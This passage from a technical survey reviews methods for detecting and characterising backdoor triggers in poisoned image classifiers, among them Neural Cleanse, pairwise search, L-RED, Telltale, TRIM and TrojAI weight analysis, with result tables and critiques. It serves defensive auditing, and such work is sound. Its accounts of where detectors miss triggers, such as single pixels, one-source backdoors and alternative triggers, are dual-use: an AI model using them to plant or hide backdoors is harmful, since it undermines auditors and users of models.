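| 0.30 | 55.8%, 50% | 74.1%, 3.7% | 97.6%, 0.3% |
| 0.35 | 66.6%, 50% | 85.1%, 3.4% | 98.9%, 0.2% |
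| 0.40 | 61.6%, 50% | 84.7%, 3.6% | 98.5%, 0.4% |

The spectral signatures method requires an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, which an auditor rarely knows, and has no practical way to tell which classes are poisoned. Xiang and colleagues therefore applied one score threshold to all classes. They chose a threshold that flagged half the clean images, a false-positive rate of 50%, and report that the method needed a rate this high to find a meaningful share of the poisoned ones.

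Even with half the clean images (25,000) flagged, spectral signatures found fewer than half the poisoned images at the three weakest settings, so flagging images at random would have worked slightly better. The comparison may slightly understate how well the method works, because it used a shared threshold, which removes more images from classes whose activations vary widely. Tran and colleagues remove a fixed number from each class.

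Xiang and colleagues applied activation clustering only to the "bird" class and always removed the cluster with more poisoned images, which relied on knowledge a real auditor would lack. The false-positive rate looks low because they divided by all 50,000 clean images. At the weakest setting, the 5.7% rate means that about 2,850 clean images were removed, all of them birds. The removed cluster held 62% of the poisoned images and 57% of the clean birds, so the split had very little to do with the trigger. At the strongest setting, it held 85% of the poisoned images and 36% of the clean birds.

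After the auditor removes the flagged images and retrains, the backdoor should be gone. With cluster impurity, the attack success rate fell almost to zero and clean accuracy did not drop. Activation clustering did poorly against the fainter triggers, and spectral signatures failed throughout. The three methods ranked the same when the poisoned images came from three source classes instead of one. In one of those tests, activation clustering disabled the backdoor but removed so many clean bird images that accuracy fell by nearly ten percentage points.

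The two older methods did much worse in these results than their original papers would suggest. According to *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review that repeats the single-pixel comparison, the marks in the CIFAR-10 tests by Tran and colleagues were more visible and easier to detect. The review also finds activation clustering less effective on harder datasets than on MNIST and traffic signs.

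The success of cluster impurity also calls for some caution, because its designers chose the test. A small blur weakens a single pixel well, but it would leave the centre of a white 3 by 3 square at full brightness. The comparison provides strong evidence for using cluster impurity against single-pixel triggers, but little evidence about larger ones.

### Telltale

In *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) use each image's loss history instead of its activations. Their method, Telltale, records the loss of every training image after each pass through the data, so 120 passes give 120 numbers per image.

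These histories are hard to compare directly. When a white square affected every class, the poisoned images had lower losses than the clean ones. When it affected only one source class, their losses were often higher. Telltale therefore processes the histories in four steps:

1. Discard the losses from before the network's validation loss levelled off.
2. Compress the remaining losses with a small neural network, which removes some of the noise.
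3. Apply a Fourier transform, which converts the sequence into fast and slow fluctuations.
4. Cluster the results with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups of points and doesn't need to know how many to look for.

The auditor needs neither trusted images nor an estimate of the poisoning rate. The method uses DBSCAN, which can group a clean dataset into one cluster. When Gao and colleagues replaced DBSCAN with k-means set to two clusters, the method flagged 51% of a clean dataset.

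On CIFAR-10 with a BadNets patch and 1% poisoning, Telltale had a detection rate of 99.90% and a false-positive rate of 0.17%. For a backdoor with one source class and cover images, the rates were 97.35% and 0.31%.

The hardest trigger to detect was Narcissus, an unchanged-label attack that needs only about 25 poisoned images in 50,000. Its detection rate is 96.00% in the text and 95.52% in a chart of the same experiment. A single run with 25 images could give 96%, by finding 24 of them, but not 95.52%. With so few images, the difference doesn't matter in practice.

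In their abstract, Gao and colleagues claim detection of at least 95.52% and false positives of at most 0.61% "in all our evaluations", which is too strong. On a clean copy of CIFAR-10, the false-positive rate was 1.24%. Against an attack designed to make poisoned and clean activations look alike, the detection rate was 95.33% and the false-positive rate was 1.97%. They also didn't test a single-pixel trigger, so we don't know whether Telltale would do as well as cluster impurity on one.

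#### How many of the flagged images are poisoned

A low false-positive rate can still produce many false alarms, because clean images greatly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose 500 of 50,000 training images are poisoned, the detection rate is 95.52% and the false-positive rate is 0.61%. The method flags 0.9552 × 500 ≈ 478 poisoned images and 0.0061 × 49,500 ≈ 302 clean ones. Only 478 of the 780 flagged images, or 61%, are poisoned.

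The share depends heavily on the number of poisoned images. The table applies different pairs of rates reported for Telltale to 50,000 images.

| Poisoned images | Detection and false-positive rates | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged | Poisoned share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.90%, 0.17% | 500 | 84 | 86% |
| 500 | 95.52%, 0.61% | 478 | 302 | 61% |
| 25 | 95.52%, 0.61% | 24 | 305 | 7% |
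| 0 | None to detect, 1.24% | 0 | 620 | 0% |

The clean dataset has 620 flagged images, almost as many as the 780 in a dataset with 500 poisoned images. An auditor therefore can't use the number of flagged images to conclude that a dataset is poisoned and has to look at what those images have in common.

Many of the false alarms are unusual images. In two of the experiments, the network had misclassified about 59% of the clean images that Telltale flagged. A blurred or mislabelled photograph could be both flagged and misclassified without containing a trigger, so the combination does not establish an attack either.

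### Reading the trigger from the flagged images

The auditor can now look for the trigger in the stored files, and it helps to sort the flagged images by label first. In the example with 780 flagged images, an attack with a single target class gives all 478 poisoned images the same label. If the 302 clean images are spread evenly over ten labels, about 30 of them share that label, so 94% of the flagged images with that label are poisoned. An all-to-all attack spreads the poisoned images over the labels too, so about 61% of the flagged images with each label are poisoned.

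#### Position and value

For a trigger that replaces a pixel, the auditor finds the most common value at each position and in each colour channel, first for the flagged images with a given label and then for the other images with that label. A pixel that has the same value in nearly all the flagged images but varies in the others is probably part of the trigger. The auditor records its coordinates and common value in the description.

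The test needs a small change for digits, because the corner of a clean digit image doesn't vary. The auditor should look for any pixel whose usual value differs between the two groups. The table uses invented figures.

| Pixel | Flagged images with the label | Other images with the label | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit, bottom-right corner | White in 94% | Black in all | Probably the trigger |
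| Digit, top-left corner | Black in all | Black in all | Background |
| Photograph, row 12, column 20 | White in 94% | No value in more than 3% | Probably the trigger |
| Photograph, row 5, column 9 | No value in more than 3% | No value in more than 3% | Ordinary picture content |

A trigger that adds to the pixel's value, like the one in the single-pixel comparison, does not give it a constant value. The auditor can instead subtract the average of its four neighbours from each pixel and compare the results. In clean photographs, this difference should average roughly zero. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.1, its average over 478 images has a standard error of 0.1/√478, or about 0.005, so an added 0.15 would be obvious. Clipping can make the average change slightly smaller than the amount the attacker added.

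If the attacker added stamped copies and left the originals in the dataset, an even simpler test is to find the training image most similar to a flagged one and subtract the two. For a single-pixel trigger, the difference is zero everywhere except at one position.

Larger marks are often visible without any of this. Chen and colleagues averaged the images in a cluster and arranged them as a mosaic of thumbnails. In one example, the average of a suspicious cluster labelled "0" was recognisably a 9. The mosaic of a cluster labelled as speed-limit signs showed stop signs with a sticker. A mosaic also works when the trigger's position varies between images, whereas averaging would blur it.

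Once the auditor has a candidate trigger, they can search the entire training set for it. This finds poisoned images that the detector missed, as well as any cover images. The number of matches gives a better estimate of the poisoning rate than the number of flagged images, provided the auditor checks for clean photographs that happen to have the same value at that position.

The trigger may also work at positions other than the one used in the training images. Xiang and colleagues found that changing a nearby pixel in the opposite direction also triggered the backdoor with very high probability. A description based on the training files should therefore record the position only as the one used in training. Testing the model can show whether neighbouring pixels also work.

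#### Source class

The retraining test from activation clustering also suggests the source class. The auditor trains a new network without the flagged images and uses it to classify them. In the digit experiments by Chen and colleagues, the new network assigned 90 to 98% of the removed poisoned images to their true source class. For stop signs labelled as speed limits, it classified only 45% as stop signs and the rest as other classes, none of them speed limits. A person can usually settle such a case by looking at a few of the images.

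The test can fail if the detector missed too many poisoned images. The new network then also learns the backdoor and gives the flagged images the attacker's label, which makes them look clean. This is a risk with the faintest trigger in the single-pixel comparison, where activation clustering left 378 of the 1,000 poisoned images in the training set.

It also does not help with unchanged-label poisoning. A marked 5 labelled "5" is classified as a 5, so l/p is high and the cluster appears clean. The auditor then has to find the source classes by testing the trigger on a trained model.

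### Images arriving at a deployed model

*Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for an operator who already knows that the model has a backdoor and which class is the target. The operator also needs about 100 clean images per class and a reconstructed trigger, which is found by searching for a small change that makes the model assign images to the target class.

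The reconstructed trigger may not look like the planted one, so searching for it in submitted images would be unreliable. Li and colleagues expected the two to produce similar activations near the end of the network, and their method compares these instead. If the target class is 5, the operator proceeds as follows:

1. Stamp the reconstructed trigger on clean images of every digit except 5.
2. Run the stamped images and some unmarked 5s through the network, and save the activations of the layer before the output.
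3. Fit a probability model to the activations of each group. This gives one model for genuine 5s and one each for stamped 0s, stamped 1s and so on.
4. When the network labels a new image as a 5, calculate how probable its activations are under each of the ten models.

If the model for genuine 5s gives the highest probability, the operator accepts the answer. If the model for stamped 1s gives the highest, the operator rejects the answer and records the image as a triggered 1. The operator doesn't have to set a threshold, because the method only picks the highest of the ten probabilities.

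Li and colleagues tested three triggers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18: a faint checkerboard, one pixel set to 255, and a white 3 by 3 box in the bottom-right corner. For each trigger, they trained one model with 1,000 poisoned images from a single source class and another with 100 poisoned images from each of the nine non-target classes.

| Trigger | Detected, one source class | Correct source, one source class | Detected, nine source classes | Correct source, nine source classes |
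|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard | 99.2% | 83.9% | 99.97% | 69.5% |
| One pixel | 98.1% | 77.3% | 94.5% | 63.2% |
| White box | 98.5% | 86.1% | 99.9% | 89.5% |

The method flagged none of the clean images from the target class, but there were only about 900, so the 95% Wilson interval for the false-positive rate extends to 0.4%. Clean images that the network misclassifies as the target class could be a harder test. For example, a clean automobile mistaken for a truck may have activations closer to those of a stamped automobile than to those of a real truck, which would lead the operator to wrongly suspect an attack.

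Detecting triggered images was much more reliable than inferring their source class. For the single-pixel trigger with nine source classes, more than a third of the inferred classes were wrong, so one flagged image is poor evidence of which classes the trigger works on. A tally over many flagged images is more useful. A class that accounts for 77% of them is very likely a source, but a class with only a few may just reflect a common confusion between classes.

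The choice of layer particularly affects how accurately the method infers the source class. When Li and colleagues used activations from the fourth-last convolutional layer, the method still detected nearly all the images with single-pixel triggers. But with nine source classes, its accuracy in identifying the source class fell from 63.2% to 37.1%.

Three older methods were worse at detecting the single pixel. With one source class and false-positive rates of roughly 5 to 11%, they detected 81%, 53% and 13% of the triggered images. The best of them, Neural Cleanse, was more accurate on the source class, at 88%, but this required retraining the network on a tenth of the clean training set, which few operators have. Li and colleagues also reported its best result over several training settings.

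#### Black-box access

An operator who rents a model can't see its activations. *Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, September 2026) describes a method called TRIM that needs only the model's answers. TRIM divides the submitted image into regions with a general-purpose segmentation program and ignores very small regions and those that cover more than a quarter of the image. It then replaces each remaining region in turn with plausible background and submits each version to the model. If the answer changes, TRIM treats that region as suspicious. Finally, it replaces all the suspicious regions together and accepts the model's answer for the repaired image.

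The table shows average results on CIFAR-10.

| Trigger size | Attack success rate without TRIM | Attack success rate with TRIM |
|---|---|---|
| 3 by 3 pixels, five attacks | 97.94% | 3.77% |
| 7 by 7 pixels, three attacks | 96.98% | 1.07% |

The averages cover different attacks. For the three attacks tested at both sizes, the small triggers succeeded 3.05% of the time with TRIM, so the larger ones were still easier to remove.

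TRIM was less successful against triggers that vary with the image. It reduced the success rate of one such attack from 98.12% to 16.34%. It also caused mistakes on clean images, because painting over part of an object can change the model's answer. In the tests with 3 by 3 triggers, average clean accuracy fell from 91.89% to 85.83%. Clean accuracy also depended on the limit on region size. On a set of larger photographs, it was 78.5% with a limit of 15% of the image and 37.4% with a limit of 75%.

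Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report no result for a single pixel, and the method may not be able to find one. In their tests on photographs, it discards regions smaller than 32 pixels, so one pixel in a large photograph would be far too small. One pixel in a CIFAR-10 image would exceed that limit, because TRIM enlarges these images from 32 to 224 pixels on each side, which turns the pixel into an area of roughly 7 by 7, or 49 pixels. The segmentation program would still have to outline that area as a separate region.

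When TRIM does find a trigger, its output helps describe it. The suspicious region gives the trigger's approximate position, which the operator has to convert to the original image's coordinates. The class the model predicts before the repair is probably the target class, and the class it predicts afterwards suggests the source class. If the log contains several such images at their original resolution, the operator can compare them pixel by pixel, as an auditor would compare training files, to find the trigger's exact position and pixel values.

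## Reconstructing a trigger from the trained model

An auditor who has downloaded a trained model usually has no poisoned images to inspect. But with the weights and a few clean images, the auditor can search for a small change that makes the model assign images to one class. Researchers call this search trigger inversion, and its result is the reconstructed trigger.

The sign of a backdoor is that one class needs a much smaller change to the image than the others. Some change will always produce the chosen label, even in a model without a backdoor. For example, if a 5 is painted over a 1, such a model will label the result a 5.

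### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) presented one of the first methods for reconstructing a trigger from a trained model. Suppose a white 4 by 4 square in the corner makes a model label every digit as a 5. Changing 16 pixels is then enough to turn any image into a 5 for the model, but a 3 takes a larger change because the model has no trigger for 3s.

The search applies the same mask m and pattern t to every clean image x:

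x' = (1 − m)x + m·t

This is the stamping formula without a separate opacity. Mask values can be anywhere from 0 to 1, so a value of 0.3 blends 30% of the pattern into a pixel. The search improves the mask in many small steps, which would be impossible if each value had to be either 0 or 1.

For each candidate target class c, the search looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

L(f(x'), c) + λ·S(m)

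over the clean images. L is the classification loss for the label c, which falls as the model assigns more of the stamped images to c. S(m) is the sum of the mask values, or simply the number of changed pixels if every value is 0 or 1. The weight λ sets the balance between the two. If λ is too high, the search returns a nearly empty mask that changes few answers, and if it is too low, the mask keeps pixels it doesn't need. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during each search so that the model gave more than 99% of the stamped images the label c.

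#### The outlier test

The auditor now has one mask size per class and must decide whether any is unusually small. The table uses invented sizes for a digit classifier.

| Candidate target | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size | 62 | 58 | 71 | 65 | 60 | 68 | 55 | 63 | 66 | 3 |
| Distance from the median | 0.5 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 59.5 |
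| Anomaly index | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 10.0 |

The median size is 62.5. The second row gives each size's distance from the median, and the median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 4.0. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 5.93, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index is the distance divided by 5.93, which for the digit 9 is 59.5/5.93 = 10.0. Neural Cleanse flags a class as a target if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so it flags 9.

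An ordinary standard deviation would work badly here because the outlier inflates it. The mask for 9 is only 2.8 standard deviations below the mean, and no value in a set of ten can be more than 2.85 standard deviations from the mean.

Wang and colleagues say that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. This doesn't mean that a flagged model is 95% likely to have a backdoor. If the mask sizes of a model without a backdoor followed a normal distribution, each class would have about a 2.3% chance of falling that far below the median, and a model with ten classes would have about a 21% chance of at least one false alarm.

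#### Tests of Neural Cleanse

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. Four had learned the backdoor from images poisoned with a white square in the bottom-right corner. These models classified digits, German traffic signs and two collections of faces. The other two were face-recognition models from the Trojan Attack, which designs a trigger to activate chosen neurons strongly and needs no access to the original training set.

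All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The test flagged only the true target class in four of the six models and one extra class in a fifth. In the sixth, which recognises 1,283 people from YouTube videos, it flagged 23 extra classes. If the scores were normally distributed, about 29 of the 1,283 classes would fall beyond the threshold by chance, but the clean version of this model had none, so chance may not fully explain the extra classes.

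The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube model, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only the 100 with the smallest masks and 100 random ones for comparison. They estimate that a full search could take up to 17 days for larger models.

The outlier test becomes unreliable when the planted trigger is large. In 32-by-32-pixel images of traffic signs, the target class was no longer an outlier once the square trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. Single-pixel triggers avoid this problem because their masks can't have a size above 1. But these tests used no trigger smaller than 16 pixels, so they don't show how reliably the search finds one pixel among hundreds.

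The test also assumes that most classes are not targets. When Wang and colleagues gave each of several classes its own trigger, the test worked with up to three of ten digits as targets, but became unreliable with more than eight of 43 traffic-sign classes. The searches still reconstructed the correct triggers, but small masks were too common to count as outliers. An auditor should look at the masks as well as the anomaly indices, because ten masks of three pixels each would be very suspicious even though none is an outlier.

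Several triggers can also share one target class. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target, and a single search found only one of them. So they repeated the search, each time retraining the model to ignore the trigger they had just found. After three rounds, all nine triggers had success rates below 5%.

### Backdoors with one source class

Neural Cleanse searches for a change that works on images from every class, so it can miss a trigger that works on only one class. In the digit example, the corner pixel turns 99% of 1s into 5s but works on only 11% of all the images that aren't already 5s. The search requires a success rate above 99% on all those images, so it has to add to the mask whatever pixels turn the other eight digits into 5s. The final mask for 5 may be about as large as the mask for any other class.

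The solution is to search separately for each pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues report that this worked on a digit model with a one-to-one backdoor. *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* develops the idea into a full method and tests it on 100 models.

#### The pairwise search

For a source class s and a target class t, the pairwise method looks for the smallest array v that satisfies

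share of clean images from s for which f(clip(x + v)) = t ≥ π

where π is the required success rate, usually 80%. There is no mask, because v is added to the image and can be zero at most pixels. The search starts with v at zero, repeatedly adjusts it to raise the average probability of class t, and stops as soon as the success rate reaches π. Stopping early keeps v small without the need to choose a penalty weight like λ.

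With ten classes, this produces 90 sizes. The method takes the reciprocal of each, so that the smallest change has the largest value, and tests whether the largest value is too large to have arisen by chance. This test first requires an estimate of which values are normal for a pair of classes with no backdoor.

If the backdoor has one target class, at most nine of the 90 pairs can belong to it. The method therefore sets aside the nine largest values and fits a curve, a gamma distribution, to the other 81. The fit allows for the fact that some of the nine may be honest too. If G(r) is the resulting probability that an honest pair has a value below r, the p-value for the largest of the 90 is

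p = 1 − G(r)^90

The method reports a backdoor if p is below 0.05. This requires G(r) to be above 0.9994, a level that only about 1 in 1,750 pairs without a backdoor would exceed. This threshold accounts for the number of comparisons, unlike the one in Neural Cleanse.

Setting aside the nine values helps the method find many more backdoors. When the fit included all 90 values, the method found only 36 of the 75 backdoors in the main experiment.

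#### Results of the pairwise search

The experiment used 25 CIFAR-10 models in each group, and the search used 100 clean images per class. The table gives the number of models flagged. For the pairwise method, a detection counts only if both the source and the target are correct, while for Neural Cleanse only the target must be correct.

| Group of 25 models | Pairwise search | Neural Cleanse, default | Neural Cleanse, Euclidean mask size |
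|---|---|---|---|
| Four-pixel trigger, one source class | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| Faint checkerboard, one source class | 23 | 4 | 16 |
| Faint checkerboard, nine source classes | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| No backdoor (false alarms) | 0 | 4 | 7 |

Neural Cleanse found every backdoor with nine source classes but missed most of the one-source backdoors at its default setting. It probably found some of the one-source backdoors because the trigger also affected classes the attacker hadn't marked. It wrongly flagged four of the 25 clean models, or 16%, which is close to the 21% rate estimated above.

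The pairwise method did much better on one-source backdoors. In the checkerboard group, it identified the target class correctly in all 25 models and got the source class wrong in two. A version that measured v by its summed change instead of its Euclidean size also found all 25 four-pixel triggers.

The comparison favours the pairwise method in one respect, because these triggers add to pixel values, as its search does, while Neural Cleanse searches for a patch that replaces them. In a further test with a trigger that replaced a patch of the image, the ordinary pairwise search failed. A version that added v to the first layer's activations instead of to the image succeeded, and it also found 72 of the 75 backdoors in the main experiment with no false alarms. However, its result is less useful for describing a trigger, because a change to activations is not a picture that can be stamped on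 an image.

Some pairs of classes, such as cars and trucks, look so alike that a small change is enough to switch the prediction from one to the other, even in a model without a backdoor. For pairs that the model already confuses, the paper proposes estimating how large a change would have produced that confusion and adding that amount to the measured size. This correction doesn't help when two classes look similar but the model rarely confuses them.

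#### The cost of searching pairs

Wang and colleagues estimate that searching pairs of classes multiplies the computation by the number of classes, whereas *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* calculates that the two methods need the same amount in theory. The estimates differ because each pairwise search uses fewer images. With ten classes and 100 images of each, Neural Cleanse runs ten searches on 900 images each and the pairwise method runs 90 searches on 100 images each, so both process 9,000 images in each round of steps. In practice the pairwise method was faster, taking 698 seconds per model compared with 912, because moving one class to the target takes fewer steps than moving nine.

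The computing time still grows quickly with the number of classes. At 14.6 seconds per search, searching all 1.6 million pairs in the YouTube model would take about nine months on one processor. Searches on a single class would take less time, but probably still too long for the method to be practical.

*L-RED* reduces the computation by running one search per target class and estimating the source classes during the search. Every possible source class starts with the same weight. As the change begins to work, the weight gradually shifts to the classes whose images move to the target most easily. If the target is 5 and the corner pixel works only on 1s, most of the weight should end up on the 1s. Putting all the weight on one class at the start would be risky, because images from a class the trigger doesn't work on may move most easily at first.

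L-RED also needs fewer clean images. With only eight images of a class, it is fairly easy to find a small change that moves most of them to any target class, so pairs without a backdoor start to look suspicious. L-RED pools the images from all the non-target classes, which makes it less likely that a small change will work by chance.

The table shows how many backdoors each method found in CIFAR-10 models. Each row combines results from ten models whose trigger is a faint pattern over the whole image and ten whose trigger is a faint 2 by 2 square.

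| Source classes | All sources at once, 8 images per class | Pairwise, 8 images per class | L-RED, 8 images per class | L-RED, 2 images per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Three | 13 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Nine | 20 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| No backdoor (false alarms) | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The pairwise method found fewer than half of the 60 backdoors here, far below its results with 100 images per class. Its own paper reports more than 80% detection with ten images per class, but for a different trigger and network. L-RED is the better choice for an auditor with very few clean images, although the same researchers designed both methods and no independent team ran this comparison.

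With eight images per class, L-RED took about as long as the pairwise search, and with two it took roughly 2.5 minutes per model. L-RED saves more time when there are more classes. On a 100-class CIFAR-100 model, it found the backdoor in under three hours using one clean image per class, while the pairwise search took several days.

### Planted and reconstructed triggers

A detector can identify the correct target class and still return a trigger that looks different from the attacker's. The table compares the original and reconstructed triggers for the six models that Wang and colleagues tested. The last column shows the overlap between the sets of neurons that respond most strongly to each trigger (the top 1% in the second-last layer). It is the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one, so 1 would mean the sets are identical.

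| Model | Size of planted trigger | Size of reconstructed trigger | Overlap in neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.0 | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.7 | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.8 | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.1 | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.2 | 0.10 |
| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0.12 |

In the first four models, the reconstructed trigger appeared in the same corner as the planted one. It was often missing some pixels, and in the colour images many of its pixels weren't white. In the two Trojan Attack models, it differed from the planted trigger in both position and appearance. All six reconstructed triggers still had success rates above 97.5%, so a high success rate doesn't show that the auditor has found the attacker's pattern.

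Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the differences. The model may not have learned the exact shape and colour of the planted trigger, and the penalty on mask size removes any pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor. The reconstructed trigger is therefore closer to the smallest pattern that activates the backdoor than to a copy of the attacker's original.

The pairwise search shows the same effect. For one planted trigger of four pixels, the search mainly changed the area around one of them. It recovered the checkerboard pattern but not its strength. In 25 models with a stronger checkerboard, the planted pattern had a Euclidean size of 1.2, while the reconstructed ones averaged 0.10, so an auditor who reported the reconstructed size as the attacker's would understate it by a factor of 12.

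The reconstructed position of a single-pixel trigger may be slightly wrong too, because neighbouring pixels can also activate the backdoor. Even the pixel with the highest success rate may not be the one the attacker chose.

Differences between the reconstructed and planted triggers matter when someone tries to repair a model. Wang and colleagues removed the 30% of neurons in one layer that responded most strongly to the reconstructed trigger. In the Trojan Attack model with the square, this cut the reconstructed trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the planted trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A tester who used only the reconstructed trigger would have concluded that the repair had mostly worked.

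#### Alternative triggers

A repair can also fail when the defender knows the planted trigger exactly. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) argue that many different image changes, which they call alternative triggers, can activate the same backdoor.

One method first runs clean images through the model with and without the planted trigger and averages the activations in each case. The difference between the averages is the direction in which the trigger moves the activations. The method then searches for a faint change to each image, of at most 32/255 per pixel value, that makes the model output the target class and moves the activations in the same direction.

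On a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets patch, the planted trigger had a success rate of 97.3% and the alternative triggers 99.8%. Abad and colleagues then applied two published repair methods to CIFAR-10 models with several kinds of backdoor.

| Repair method | Planted trigger after repair | Alternative triggers after repair |
|---|---|---|
| BAN, which retrains the model while disturbing its neurons | 8–21% | 74–87% |
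| NAD, which retrains it to imitate a clean model's inner layers | 7–10% | 63–85% |

The planted trigger now worked on close to the 10% of images expected by chance, but the alternative triggers still worked on most images. Abad and colleagues conclude that a defender can detect a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, and that disabling one trigger isn't enough to remove the backdoor.

The first conclusion agrees with the results for Neural Cleanse, where inexact triggers were enough to identify the target class. The second is harder to judge, because the alternative triggers may partly be ordinary adversarial examples. The search changes each image separately, and separate changes of this size can usually fool a classifier with no backdoor too. A standard adversarial attack, which doesn't use the backdoor direction, also reached 99.9% on the model with the BadNets patch. Abad and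 colleagues acknowledge that a high success rate alone doesn't show that a change uses the backdoor, which is why their search includes the activations. But the search rewards movement in the backdoor direction, so finding such movement afterwards is only weak evidence that the change uses the backdoor.

Running the same search on a clean model would be a useful comparison. Abad and colleagues point out that a single alternative trigger that worked on many images would be stronger evidence, but they leave that for future work.

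### Natural Trojans

A small reconstructed trigger can also come from a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) call the weaknesses that produce such triggers natural Trojans. Their report covers TrojAI, a research programme on backdoor detection that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2019. Their example is a model that learns to associate cows with grass because its training photographs usually show cows in fields. Someone could then exploit that association much like a planted trigger.

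Natural Trojans cause false alarms in trigger inversion because the search measures only how small a change is, not where the weakness came from. According to Reese and colleagues, natural Trojans were common in an early TrojAI test round whose models had not been trained to resist adversarial examples.

One TrojAI team built a method called Ex-Ray to separate the two cases. It checks whether a reconstructed trigger merely adds features that normally distinguish the two classes. For example, a search on a clean digit model might find that a short bar near the top turns 1s into 7s. The bar is part of the normal difference between a 1 and a 7, so the trigger is probably natural. A bright corner pixel that turns 1s into 5s is unrelated to the normal difference between those digits, which suggests that someone planted the trigger.

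Ex-Ray makes this comparison inside the network, in three steps:

1. Find the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two classes. Copying their activations from 7s into 1s should make the model answer 7, and copying them from 1s into 7s should make it answer 1.
2. Find the corresponding set for ordinary 1s and 1s that carry the reconstructed trigger.
3. Compare the two sets. If they overlap substantially, treat the trigger as natural.

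Adding Ex-Ray improved the overall accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% and of another detector, ABS, by 17 to 41%. However, Ex-Ray could misclassify a planted trigger as a natural feature if the attacker chose one that resembled a real feature of the target class, such as a bar near the top of a 1, which might look natural.

An auditor can also repeat the control test with independently trained models. If the reconstructed trigger works on those models too, it probably works because of the classes themselves or a bias the training sets share.

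### Trigger inversion and weight analysis in TrojAI

TrojAI gave research teams sets of clean and backdoored models, then tested their detectors on models the teams couldn't see. The two main approaches to emerge were trigger inversion, which runs the model many times to search for a trigger, and weight analysis, which looks for statistical irregularities in the weights without running the model on any images.

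A typical weight-analysis method calculates simple statistics for each layer's weights, such as their mean, maximum and spread. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these statistics from models already labelled as clean or backdoored. The classifier gives each new model a score.

The table shows results for one such method. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

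| Test round | AUC | Time for all models |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 9 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| Object detection in images | 0.75 | 34 hours |

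Weight analysis was fast and often very accurate, but none of these rounds tested image classifiers. The closest task is object detection, where weight analysis had one of its two lowest scores and took much longer than usual.

The method also became less accurate as models grew, even when the dataset and type of trigger stayed the same. One explanation is that many tiny weight changes can add up to a working backdoor in a large model, while a small model needs larger changes that are easier to notice. Reese and colleagues advise caution about this explanation. Larger models also produce more statistics, so the classifier needs more example models to learn from, and different network designs are hard to compare.

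They describe trigger inversion as "arguably the most successful approach" in the competitive rounds, especially with the larger models tested later. It takes much more computing, though, and several teams worked on reducing the amount of computation or improving the search.

To reduce computation, K-Arm works on one candidate target class at a time, favouring classes whose reconstructed triggers are small or shrinking quickly but occasionally returning to the others. This reduced scanning time by 62 to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. In one TrojAI model, the true target class had a larger reconstructed trigger than many other classes until the fifth round of searching, so a method that permanently dropped classes after the first round could have missed it.

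TopoTrigger searches for several different triggers in each model and favours those made of one connected piece. This preference suits stickers, squares and single pixels, but it could make a trigger of scattered pixels harder to find. FeatureRE searches the activations as well as the image, so it can find triggers, such as style changes, that no single mask and pattern can describe.

### What each method returns

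A detector's output determines how much of a trigger description the auditor can complete. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | Target class | Source class | Reconstructed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Yes | No | Mask and pattern |
| Pairwise search on images | Yes | One class | Array of changes to add |
| Pairwise search on activations | Yes | One class | No image pattern |
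| L-RED | Yes | Only suggested by the weights | Array of changes to add |
| Weight analysis | No | No | None |

A mask and pattern are the most useful result for a patch trigger, because the auditor can stamp them on clean images of every class and measure the source-by-target table, including the source classes that Neural Cleanse leaves out. An array of changes works the same way, except that the auditor adds it to the image instead of pasting it.

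The source class from a pairwise search also needs this check. The search returns only the most extreme pair, and its designers found it hard to distinguish a backdoor with several intended source classes from one that had spread to similar classes. If the search returns automobiles and trucks, the auditor still has to stamp the trigger on images from the other eight classes.

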